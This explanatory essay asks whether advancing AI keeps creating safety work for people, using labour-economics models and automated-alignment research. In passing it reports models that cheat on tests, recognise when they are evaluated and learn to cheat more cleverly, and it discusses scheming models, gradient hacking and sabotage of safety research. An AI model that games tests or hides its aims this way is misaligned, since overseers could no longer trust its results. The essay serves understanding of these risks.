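# The moving-target argument: do advances in AI keep creating safety work for people?

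## The claim, the reply and the terms both use

According to the moving-target argument, people will remain necessary to the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, because that work concerns the most capable AI systems and each gain in capability creates tasks that existing tools handle badly. The reply is that AI is itself a general-purpose tool, and a system able enough to pose a new problem may also be able enough to solve it. The task would then pass to a machine soon after it appears, perhaps at once. The dispute matters to people choosing careers in the field now and to AI companies. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, the companies have all but admitted that self-improving AI would force them to hand safety work to AI itself.

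The argument has no canonical text. Its steps appear separately in research agendas, forum posts and interviews, and people who accept one step do not always accept the next.

### Safety tasks and the capability frontier

A safety task is work meant to find, measure, prevent or fix harmful behaviour or dangerous ability in an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control after deployment, and societal resilience, which means preparing for the failures that still happen.

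To find out whether a new AI model can break into computer systems, testers usually run a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, received a request for a "hard mode" cybersecurity benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

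Correcting a bad behaviour is a different sort of work. A researcher proposes a change to the model's training, runs it, and checks that the fix works outside the test and has not damaged the model's general ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, describe this as a slow loop limited by researchers' time. Deception, sycophancy (flattering users) and jailbreaks (cunningly worded requests that get a model to give forbidden help) are well-characterised failures, meaning that they already have a definition and accepted tests.

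Finally, somebody has to judge whether a model may be released. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the product of this work an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can put a model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so the assessor has only indirect evidence and must decide how much weight to give each piece. This is a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement errs systematically on it.

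The capability frontier is the set of abilities of the most capable AI systems at a given time, and a model generation is the interval between one leading model and the next that is clearly more capable. The most capable models are not always public. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks inside the developer Anthropic in 2026, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* it examined three internal models that were better than any released to the public. Downloadable models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability, by the Singapore agenda's estimate. A dangerous ability that only one company's model has today may therefore be available to anyone within a year.

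### The argument, step by step

Laid out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Safety work concerns the most capable AI systems.
2. Each gain in capability creates problems that earlier systems did not have.
3. Existing tools handle those problems poorly.
4. So people must do the new tasks.
5. So demand for people in safety work persists for as long as capability keeps rising.

Only part of AI safety work concerns the most capable systems. Anthropic's alignment team, for example, studies what research today will help developers make their future systems safe (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers or users intend). Other safety work has little to do with the most capable systems. The Singapore agenda describes the science for addressing the sexual abuse of children through AI images as comparatively mature, but lacking common standards and adoption. It also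 notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Such work may employ many people, but the moving-target argument does not explain why.

The problem of oversight gives the clearest support for the idea that new abilities bring new problems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people cannot reliably check a system smarter than they are. It adds that models at the time did not yet pose this difficulty, because people could still understand their work by reading it. Bowkis and colleagues argue more generally that the range of harmful strategies open to a model grows with its ability, so there is more to test for and each strategy is harder to detect.

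More capable models do not necessarily behave worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misconduct fell in five of the nine successors and rose in four, including increases of 22.8 percentage points in the Grok family and 14.9 in the GPT family. But a fixed set of scenarios can detect only the kinds of misconduct its designers thought of, so the comparison cannot show whether the newer models brought new kinds of problems.

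People close to the work disagree about how well existing safety tools perform. Axios reports that many leading models now score so highly on routine cyber tests that the scores no longer measure much. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told the outlet that models cheat more and learn to recognise when they are being tested. In the lectures *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who helped invent the standard method for training models on human feedback, says that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. By contrast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise stronger AI, have worked better than he expected. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's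 Alignment Science team, says leading models have become more aligned with every iteration. But Transformer reports that he concedes the field is still working "on easy mode", since the models are not really superhuman yet.

Even if the tools fail at the new tasks, it doesn't follow that people must do them, because the available researchers may fail at them too. The better case for people depends on particular kinds of task. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes giving AI every safety task with a numerical score that anyone can check. People would still choose what to score, build threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) and interpret surprising results. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly sets apart conceptual research, which has no verifiable measure of progress. He expects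 that automating experiments first would make it more urgent to specify well what the experiments should measure.

Both authors give people a role because some work is hard to check, whereas in the moving-target argument people have a role because the work is new. But new work is not always hard to check. A new task with a clear score could go to a machine as soon as someone thinks of it, while an old task without one might stay with people for years.

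The terms for the last step, from tasks to lasting demand, come from labour economics. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the loss of work to people when machines take over their tasks the displacement effect. The reinstatement effect is the gain in work for people when new tasks appear in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning that they are the better choice once the other uses of each worker's or machine's time are counted. An AI system might write test code a hundred times as fast as a person and review the results twice as fast. If computing time is scarce, it makes sense to use it for the code and leave the reviewing to the person, although the machine is faster at both. The person's advantage matters little once machine time becomes so cheap that nobody has to choose between uses for it.

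In these terms, the moving-target argument is a forecast that reinstatement will keep up with displacement within AI safety. Economists do not take this for granted in the economy as a whole. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists AI oversight and human verification among the new tasks that AI creates for people, but gives reasons why displacement may outpace their creation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whether AI will generate new labour-intensive tasks at scale "remains uncertain".

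In a footnote, Acemoglu and Restrepo mention new tasks in which machines have the advantage, such as automated detection, but they reserve the term "new tasks" for those that favour people. Their framework also assumes that people have the edge in newer tasks. The term by itself therefore doesn't settle whether a new way of testing an AI system favours people, which is the point in dispute.

The number of people in the field has grown so far. Transformer cites an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and six times as many by 2025. More capable AI may have drawn them in, but so may larger budgets and growing alarm, and the headcount doesn't show how much each contributed.

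### A definition and a prediction

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a sentence that people can take in two ways: "safety work is always at the frontier."

Taken as a definition, the claim that safety research is always at the frontier is close to a truism. Once a problem is solved for last year's models, researchers stop calling it a research problem and move on to this year's. Similarly, news is always about recent events, whether journalists or software write it. If AI systems did all safety research from tomorrow, the research would still be at the frontier. No observation could count against the claim in this sense, and it implies nothing about employment.

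Taken as a prediction, the sentence means that new problems keep arriving and resist automation long enough that people have to deal with them. Either half could be false. A new generation of models might need no new tests, or it might need many and AI might write them all. Observations often bear on only one half. Chen and colleagues, for example, note that their benchmarks need fresh curation for each model because the problems become easier as models improve. This is good evidence of a steady supply of new work but no evidence that a person has to do the curating.

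The two readings are easy to confuse in conversation. Someone who doubts the prediction may hear the definition offered in its defence, agree with the definition, and then be treated as having accepted the conclusion about jobs too.

### Where the reply strikes

The reply is directed at the phrase "existing tools". Bowkis and colleagues model AI development as a sequence of agents, in which Agent N works with human researchers on the safety of its successor, Agent N+1. After its release, Agent N+1 helps them examine Agent N+2. The newest model therefore both creates the latest safety tasks and is the latest tool for doing them, so "the tools of that moment" could mean Agent N or Agent N+1.

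If Agent N helps examine Agent N+1, the scheme depends on the size of the gap between them. The hope is that each step stays small enough for the older agent to do the extra research. If Agent N+1 is the helper, the gap disappears, but we lose the reason to trust its help, because it would be helping to examine itself. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, argues more generally in the Transformer article that AI capable enough to be of real help with safety would also be in a position to disempower humanity, so a good deal of alignment has to come first.

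How much this matters depends on the task. Canal's unpublished software flaws are a good example. One leading AI company dismissed his worry about their price and told him that its model could search the open internet as an "exploit finder". If the company is right, the ability that created the need for a harder test would also supply the flaws for that test. Outsiders could check whether each flaw was real, but nobody could check the model's assessment of its own fitness for release in that way.

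The two camps disagree about the automation delay, the time between a task's first appearance and the point at which AI does it acceptably without a person. In its strong form, the reply is that the delay falls to zero. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Remote Labor Index* that an AI able to do all current remote work would probably have the general skills to "automate new jobs as they arise". The electronic calculator, by contrast, replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do their next jobs. AI was far from that level in 2025, when the best agent they tested completed 2.5% of their freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a similar idea in a January 2026 essay, calling AI a "general labor substitute for humans", though Fortune (2026) reports that his framing has since shifted.

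The strong form requires more than ability, because its definition includes the word "acceptably" and people may be unable to tell whether work on a hard-to-supervise task is acceptable. An AI system could produce a persuasive release assessment within an hour of the request, and the delay would appear to be zero even though the true delay might be years.

In its weak form, the reply is only that the delay shrinks. This is easier to believe, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the amount of work people have depends on how fast new tasks arrive as well as on how long people keep each one. Suppose ten new safety tasks appear every month and people keep each for a year. People then have about 120 tasks at any moment. If the delay halves, the number falls to 60, but if tasks also begin to arrive twice as fast, it returns to 120. Both changes may well be happening together.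 METR's best guess, as 80,000 Hours reports it, is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published test scores as showing about 1.4.

However, this reasoning holds only if the delay before AI can do a new kind of task is long enough for people to learn the task and then do it. If they need three months and the delay is six weeks, the task is gone before anyone is useful at it. For a person looking for work, a delay that short is no better than none.

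In 2023 OpenAI set a goal of building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and the term now covers AI agents that propose, run and revise experiments meant to make models behave as intended. Chen and colleagues built their agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it on a target model for about 30 minutes and keeps revising to improve the scores.

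### What the evidence can test

Only the predictive reading can be tested, and different evidence bears on different parts of it. Economic models, including the task models that grew out of Acemoglu and Restrepo's work, can show how demand for people would change if the delay shrank while new tasks came faster, but not which of their assumptions hold in AI safety. The history of work after earlier technologies can show whether new tasks appeared and how long people kept them, but those technologies were mostly specialised, whereas the reply depends on AI being general.

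Recorded cases in which models outran the safety tools are evidence about whether new problems arise and whether the tools fail. They are a skewed sample, since cases where the tools kept working are less likely to be recorded, and they rarely settle whether the fix needed a person. Experiments with automated alignment researchers come closest to testing whether safety work resists automation. So far these systems work best on well-understood failures that can be scored with a benchmark, so their success may not carry over to judgements about release. Measurements of how much research AI already does can reveal a trend in the delay, again mainly for work that is easy to grade. Forecasts extend the trend, and they are only as reliable as the forecasters' record and reasoning.

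## Economic models of new tasks and their automation

Economists have argued for years about a general version of this dispute, in which automation displaces people from existing tasks across the whole economy while new tasks bring them back into work. In their models, people's work depends on several conditions, and the speed of AI progress is only one of them.

### A moving window of tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, place every task in the economy on a line, from the oldest and simplest to the newest and most complex. At any time, the economy uses only the tasks between N − 1 and N. When someone invents a new task, N rises slightly and the oldest task drops out of use. Machines can do the tasks up to a point I within this range, and only people can do those above it. Because the range has a length of one, N − I is the share of tasks in use that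 only people can do.

Suppose N is 100 and I is 99.4, so that 60% of tasks need a person. Some years later N is 101 and I is 100.4. None of the original tasks is still in use, and everyone who did them has had to learn something else, but 60% of tasks still need a person. The moving-target argument describes this situation.

The gap stays the same only if automation raises I exactly as fast as invention raises N. That would be a coincidence if nothing connected the two, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's main result is that market forces can connect them. Suppose a burst of automation pushes I ahead. People then compete for a smaller share of the tasks, so producing things with human labour becomes cheaper. Firms save less by replacing cheaper workers, so further automation becomes less profitable, while inventing tasks that employ people becomes more profitable. Researchers shift their effort towards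 new tasks, N catches up, and the gap widens again.

The force that slows automation can fail if using machines is cheap enough in the long run, compared with paying wages, that automating every task is profitable. I then catches up with N permanently. Even a steady gap between I and N doesn't protect everyone. When Acemoglu and Restrepo add workers with different skills to their model, inequality grows while either automation or the creation of new tasks is speeding up.

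This brake probably doesn't work in AI safety, because it relies on inventors responding to the wages of the workers they might replace. AI companies don't build more capable models to save on the salaries of a few hundred safety researchers, so a fall in those salaries would hardly slow AI progress. New safety tasks appear because models gain new capabilities, not because safety researchers' wages have fallen. Progress in AI therefore drives both automation and the creation of new tasks, and wages don't keep the two in balance.

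The model assumes that people have an advantage over machines in newer tasks, and this assumption matters more here than any of the model's results. The newer the task, the more productive people are relative to machines, so people always do a task first, though machines may take it over later. Acemoglu and Restrepo contrast people with horses, which had no such advantage in new and more complex work when engines replaced them. Those who reply to the moving-target argument deny that this assumption holds for AI, so the model can't refute their reply.

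### Counting the open tasks

The following model uses four invented numbers to illustrate how faster progress affects people's work. It does not come from any of the economists discussed here.

Suppose each model generation brings c new safety tasks and lasts g months. AI takes over a task k generations after it first appears, and a person needs h months to become useful at it. At any moment, the tasks from the latest k generations are still open to people, so there are c × k open tasks. The automation delay is k × g months. Someone who starts learning a task the day it appears has a window of k × g − h months to do useful work on it.

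| Case | c | k | g (months) | h (months) | Open tasks (ck) | Delay (kg) | Window (kg − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 6 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 | 48 months | 42 months |
| Generations twice as fast | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 24 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Twice as fast, and AI takes over after one generation | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 months | none |

In the formula, the number of open tasks doesn't depend on the length of a generation, because faster arrivals and shorter delays cancel out, as in the earlier example of ten new tasks a month. So faster progress alone does not shrink the list, but a fall in k does. In the last row, AI needs one generation instead of four, and the list shrinks from 24 tasks to six.

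Speed alone can still shut people out. With k at four and h at six months, once a generation lasts only a month and a half, people have no time to become useful on a task before it is automated, although 24 tasks are still open. Their contribution shrinks before then. If people need six months for each new task, the number of tasks on which someone is already useful is c × (k − h/g), which falls from 21 of the 24 at the starting point to 18 when generations last six months and 12 when they last three. A survey of unsolved safety problems would show no change, while newcomers would find it harder and harder to contribute.

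The illustration measures the delay in generations, which makes sense if AI takes over a task when a clearly better model comes along. But some delays depend on calendar time. Collecting examples of a rare failure, or convincing a regulator that an automated test is reliable, may take years however fast models improve. If the delay stays at 48 months while generations shrink from twelve months to six, k rises from four to eight and the list grows from 24 tasks to 48. Faster progress then gives people more to do, at least for as long as they can keep up. But each new model may also be better than the last at unfamiliar work, which would lower k. Most of the dispute between the moving-target argument and the reply is about which effect is stronger.

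The learning time can change too. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models workplaces in which novices learn tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody can fully write down, by working beside experts. Automating entry-level work raises output immediately. But if the best experts then take on fewer novices, some novices train under weaker experts and have less to pass on when they later teach. New tasks that need many workers have the opposite effect, because they bring more novices to the best experts.

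Ide's model gives a reason to worry that h could rise, though it isn't about safety research and he notes that direct evidence of novices moving between experts in this way is scarce. Junior safety researchers often learn by running experiments for experienced colleagues, and AI agents can now run some of those experiments. If h rose from six months to twelve in the second row of the table, the window would shrink from 18 months to 12, even if the AI's ability to do the new task didn't change. An AI tutor might lower h.

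### Whether tasks have a limit of complexity

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that innovation creates new jobs by recombining existing tasks rather than adding new ones. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task people can. The tasks they have in mind are "atomistic", small operations such as recalling a theory, preparing a slide or recognising the expression on a student's face. For example, prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI models, became a job only with generative AI. But it consists of things people had long done, which are deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result, judging it and deciding whether to try again.

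A new safety test can be broken into steps in the same way. Somebody thinks of a possible harm, writes a scenario in which a model could cause it, runs the model, reads what it did and decides whether that counts as misconduct. If AI can already do each step, only the combination is new, and AI could carry out the test on the day somebody thinks of it. This is a serious challenge to the moving-target argument, because it means that a task's being new doesn't reserve it for people. The challenge is weak where it assumes that the steps stay the same from one test to the next. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply is rude and deciding whether an AI system is concealing its aims are both "judging the output", but an AI that can do the first may be nowhere near doing the second.

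In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can automate tasks up to a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computers and algorithms improve. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure a task's complexity by the computing power ("compute") that a machine needs for it. A task that people find easy can be complex in this sense. Walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a machine a great deal of computation. An addition takes a machine one operation, although a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

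The outcome then depends on whether task complexity has a limit. If it does, the automation frontier passes the most complex task in finite time, and nothing is left that only people can do. Korinek and Suh expect a limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity, so whatever people do must take a finite amount of computation. If there is no limit, some tasks always lie beyond the frontier, but wages still eventually collapse if too few hard tasks remain.

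Korinek and Suh simulate several scenarios without claiming to know which is real. In the business-as-usual scenario, task complexity has no limit, and wages rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century. Two other scenarios use the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 forecast that AGI might arrive in five to 20 years. In these, output grows about ten times as fast as under business as usual, and wages collapse as AI approaches the last tasks. In a mixed scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then recover once the economy has built up enough capital to make workers scarce again.

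Korinek and Suh's model assumes that people can do every task, however complex, but real people can't. More capable systems may need ever more complex checks, which would put safety work in the model's case with no limit on how complex tasks can get. Even then, safety work might not keep creating work for people, because a check that requires more thought than a human brain can supply creates none, even if no machine can do it either.

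A further difficulty is that wages can fall long before the last task is automated. In one worked example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the tasks depend heavily on one another. Wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by some 85% starting from about 83%. Once machines can do ten tasks in every eleven, labour earns no more than the same amount of capital, because everyone has crowded into the few remaining tasks. If AI displaces large numbers of programmers and scientists, many of them will apply for whatever safety work is left.

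### Learning new tasks as fast as people do

The claim that the automation delay will fall to zero is easiest to defend in terms of learning. AI models have acquired most of their skills from very large numbers of examples, and a new task has none. People therefore have to do the task first, and AI later learns from their work. This is one reason the delay, k, is greater than zero.

This head start depends on AI being worse than people at unfamiliar work, which may change. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the use of stored knowledge and practised skill, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. An AI with a lot of crystallised and little fluid intelligence would be excellent at established work and poor at anything new, which is roughly what Acemoglu and Restrepo assume about machines. An AI with more fluid intelligence than people would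 learn each new task sooner than they could. According to the argument, if such an AI also cost no more than human labour, new tasks would be automated as soon as they appeared, and people would have none to move to.

The argument doesn't quite support that conclusion, because an AI that learns faster than people still takes some time to learn. Only an AI that needed no learning time would eliminate the automation delay. If a person needs six months to learn a task and the AI needs three, the delay is three months, but there is never a period when the person can do the task and the AI can't. The delay matters for safety because nobody can do the task well during those three months, while the model that made it necessary may already be in use.

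The argument also treats learning as a single ability that is either above or below the human level. An AI could learn most new tasks faster than people do but learn a few more slowly, and those few could keep people employed in a field for a long time. High fluid intelligence would also help less with hard-to-supervise tasks, because the learner can't tell whether an attempt succeeded.

### When computing power is scarce

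The condition about cost leads to an objection from comparative advantage. Even if AI learned every new task as quickly as people do, it might not make sense to use it for all of them. Suppose an AI agent can do a safety review as well as a person, on chips that would otherwise earn the company $3,000, and a person would do the review for $2,000. The company should hire the person. So the delay in automation could last for years after AI is able to do the work, as long as computing power stays scarce.

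In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith objects to the common view in the AI industry that its products will put a lot of people out of work. His optimistic forecast depends on what else AI chips could be used for, so cheaper chips do not refute it by themselves.

Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* gives two reasons to expect computing power to stay scarce. The stronger one is that demand for it grows faster than its cost falls, because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile. The other is that chips are approaching physical limits. Gate pitch, the spacing of transistor gates on a chip, is now about 48 nanometres, while the smallest possible gate would be one carbon atom wide, at 0.34 nanometres. The article concludes that density can improve only about 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and a chip has two dimensions, so on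 the same reasoning density could rise by the square of that, nearly 20,000-fold. Companies can also build more chips.

How scarce computing power is today depends on how much a machine needs to match a person. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, using a 2023 estimate, and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If an artificial safety researcher needed as much computation as a brain, replacing the 600 or so people who worked on catastrophic AI risk in 2025 would take between 0.6% and 60% of the world's computing power. That range is too wide to show whether computing power is scarce, and the brain is a poor guide to how much computation a machine needs for a particular task, as the example of addition shows. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power also grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007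 and has grown about a thousandfold again since then.

Comparative advantage also protects human jobs less than it seems to. According to *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, no economic law ensures as many jobs as people who want them, or pay above any particular level. People still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, objects more generally that the concept relies on simplifying assumptions, which fail in circumstances very different from those they suit.

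The comparative advantage argument assumes that it doesn't matter when a result arrives, but in safety work it can. If a company wants to release a model next week and a person needs three months to review it, hiring that person means delaying the release as well as paying a salary. The delay hurts the company more if a rival is making progress. To get an answer sooner, the company might use chips for the review even if it could use them profitably elsewhere.

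### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo, who co-wrote the 2018 model and now sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, goes further than these objections. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, so the quantity of that work has to grow too, or its value rises without limit. His examples include energy production, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows, without becoming enormously valuable. He suggests that this may include the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

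He then assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Under those conditions, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work.

Restrepo explains why comparative advantage, which suggests that machines and people should specialise, doesn't rule out automating all bottleneck work. Suppose only people did one kind of bottleneck work. Because the number of people is limited, the amount of that work would stay fixed while machines produced more and more of everything else. The shortage would hold back the whole economy, and the work would become steadily more valuable until it was worth using computing power to do it. People could still do it alongside the machines, but the work would no longer depend on them.

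Restrepo lists reducing existential risks among the bottleneck work to which computing power may be allocated. Existential risks are threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, and much AI safety research is about one of them, the risk from AI. If he is right, comparative advantage protects human jobs least in the most important part of the field. A company might have people check the tone of its customer-service chatbot while it uses AI to judge whether its next model is dangerous.

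Restrepo mentions existential risk only as a passing example, and his mathematics doesn't show that safety work is a bottleneck. That depends on whether the amount of safety work has to grow along with AI. If a fixed amount were enough, people could supply it indefinitely. But according to the moving-target argument, capability gains keep creating more. The more strongly someone believes this, the more it seems that a limited number of people can't supply enough safety work, and the greater the pressure to automate it.

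Restrepo's result is about where the economy ends up. It leaves open the order in which machines take over tasks, and he doesn't claim that essential work goes first. When computing power is the constraint, machines start with the tasks within each skill that need the least computation. A safety task that needed an enormous amount of computation might therefore stay with people for a long time, however essential it was. But he also finds that if science starts out behind what its resources could support, it is efficient to give it a larger share of computing power at first. Safety research, so far as it is science, could then be automated relatively early.

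The press has drawn a more comforting conclusion from the paper. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Restrepo as arguing that most human work will stay with people because it isn't worth automating. Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, but he proves only that some supplementary work may stay with people. Even if most work did stay with people, that should not reassure those who work on catastrophic risk.

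Restrepo also assumes an efficient, competitive economy, in which computing power goes wherever it adds most to output. Safety fits this assumption badly because the benefit of preventing a disaster is spread over everyone, and no company can charge for it. AI companies may therefore give safety less computing power than an efficient economy would, and people would keep their jobs in safety because the work is underfunded.

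In this economy, a worker can't earn more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose a machine would need 1,000 units of computing power a month to do a safety researcher's hardest work, and each unit is worth $20 in other uses. Nobody would pay the researcher more than $20,000 a month. If a better algorithm cut the requirement to 100 units, the limit would fall to $2,000. Restrepo finds that total wages still end up higher than before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

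Before that point, if the pace of automation depends on better algorithms rather than more chips, people whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large premium because essential work can't be done without them. Their pay drops immediately once AI learns the last of their tasks. High pay for safety researchers is therefore weak evidence that their work is secure, since in this model pay can be highest just before the drop.

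### Work that people keep by choice

People might also keep some tasks because others prefer that a person do them, even if machines could do everything better and more cheaply. Audiences still watch people play chess, although computers have long been stronger, because they care about how the game is played and by whom. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges. In their simulations, having enough of these jobs keeps labour scarce and wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

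For safety work, the argument would have to be moral. Many people think humans ought to decide how AI systems behave, even if a machine would decide better. How well this belief protects human work depends on the reason for it. If people insist on human judges because they are more reliable, that reason disappears once AI becomes more reliable than people. But if the reason is that those who bear the consequences of a decision should have a say in it, it remains however much AI improves.

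The second reason for keeping people on a task is hard to apply to most safety work. A test for software vulnerabilities is meant to find them, so if AI finds more, keeping a person on the job makes everyone less safe. The second reason applies much better to decisions such as how much risk the public should accept from a new model. People could keep making those decisions for as long as they liked, but each model generation needs only a few, which a few people can make.

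## Why safety tasks might be harder to hand to AI than other new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume in their model that people start with an advantage in every new task. The case for people in AI safety can rest on a narrower claim, that it may be unwise to hand certain safety tasks to an AI even after it has become good at them.

### Doing the work and knowing that it is done

An AI company might keep a task with people because AI can't do it, or because nobody can tell whether AI has done it. Progress in AI can remove the first obstacle without removing the second. Suppose today's agents can't find the flaw in a complicated encryption program. If next year's agent finds it and proves it by breaking into a test copy, the company no longer needs a person for that task. But suppose the company asks an agent whether its next model is secretly pursuing aims of its own, and the agent writes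 a long, careful report concluding that the model isn't. Next year's agent would write a better report, but the company still wouldn't know whether to believe it.

The reply to the moving-target argument relies on AI becoming able to do tasks it couldn't do before. But better AI doesn't by itself make work easier to check. Once AI can do a task, only the difficulty of checking its work can give people a role. Even then, nothing forces a company to keep people in that role, and a company in a hurry could accept the AI's work unchecked.

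If safety tasks do take longer to automate than other new tasks, the most likely reason is that their results are harder to see. The results of most other new tasks are visible from the start or soon after. For example, a company that tries a new way of selling insurance can see whether it sells policies.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues make the fullest argument that checking is the obstacle. They examine a plan to build a chain of agents, each of which helps people assess the safety of the next. The chain starts with an Agent 0 that people are satisfied isn't scheming. People hand over a larger share of the research at each step, until the chain reaches a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability.

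Each assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that about 1% of the models given a 1% chance of scheming really are scheming. It must also establish that people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the next agent. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of ten assessments would all be right only about 60% of the time.

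Bowkis and colleagues worry that the plan could produce convincing research with errors that nobody has noticed, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model believing it was safe. They set aside the possibilities that Agent 0 sabotages the research and that nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe. In the second case, the company would at least know it had no solution and could stop.

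Their explanation starts from Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but anyone can look at it and check the answer. When a task is hard to supervise, asking more people helps less than one would hope, because many of them make the same mistake.

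Research that makes AI more capable mostly has a clear measure of success. Developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. Alignment research has no equivalent score, because the direct test would be to release a model and see whether it causes serious harm, which isn't safe. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests, weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a more powerful model in the real world, and that judgement is imprecise and hard to supervise.

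Work that looks well defined also requires such judgements. An agent that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, and how to interpret what the model did and present the results. In the early stages of automation, people would set the targets and judge how far the results generalise. Later, agents would invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and people would act more like a funding body reading its grant-holders' work. A flaw in an agent's measure of success would then affect all the research that uses that measure.

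One reply is that other sciences also depend on fuzzy judgement and still make progress. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, the supposed medium for light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and say that repeated testing corrected the error. Such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. In alignment, an overoptimistic assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake, which might do irreversible damage.

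That answer is strongest for future models. With present ones, repeated correction mostly works because the mistakes are survivable, so a company can release a model, see it misbehave and retrain it. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to write down what they intend or act in obviously deceptive ways. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect a long delay in automating today's routine safety work. It applies once errors become irreversible, and nobody knows which model generation will reach that point.

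### Why many reassuring results can mislead

Even when each piece of evidence is sound, an assessor can misjudge the overall risk. Suppose Agent N has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they are very reassuring. But they may all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten fail, and the risk is much higher than an assessor would think from counting the papers.

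Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this problem worse. Copies of one model share the same training data, parameters and biases, whereas ten human researchers share some biases but differ at least somewhat. The dependencies can also be hard to find, because a group of papers may depend on one another even when no two of them do. And dependencies can appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training to protect its goals (gradient hacking), every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at the same time.

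Forecasters face the same difficulty, as do engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and both have tools for it. Bayesian belief networks, for example, are diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which others. They help only with dependencies that someone has noticed, so they leave out a shared assumption that nobody has thought to question.

### Errors that reviewers miss

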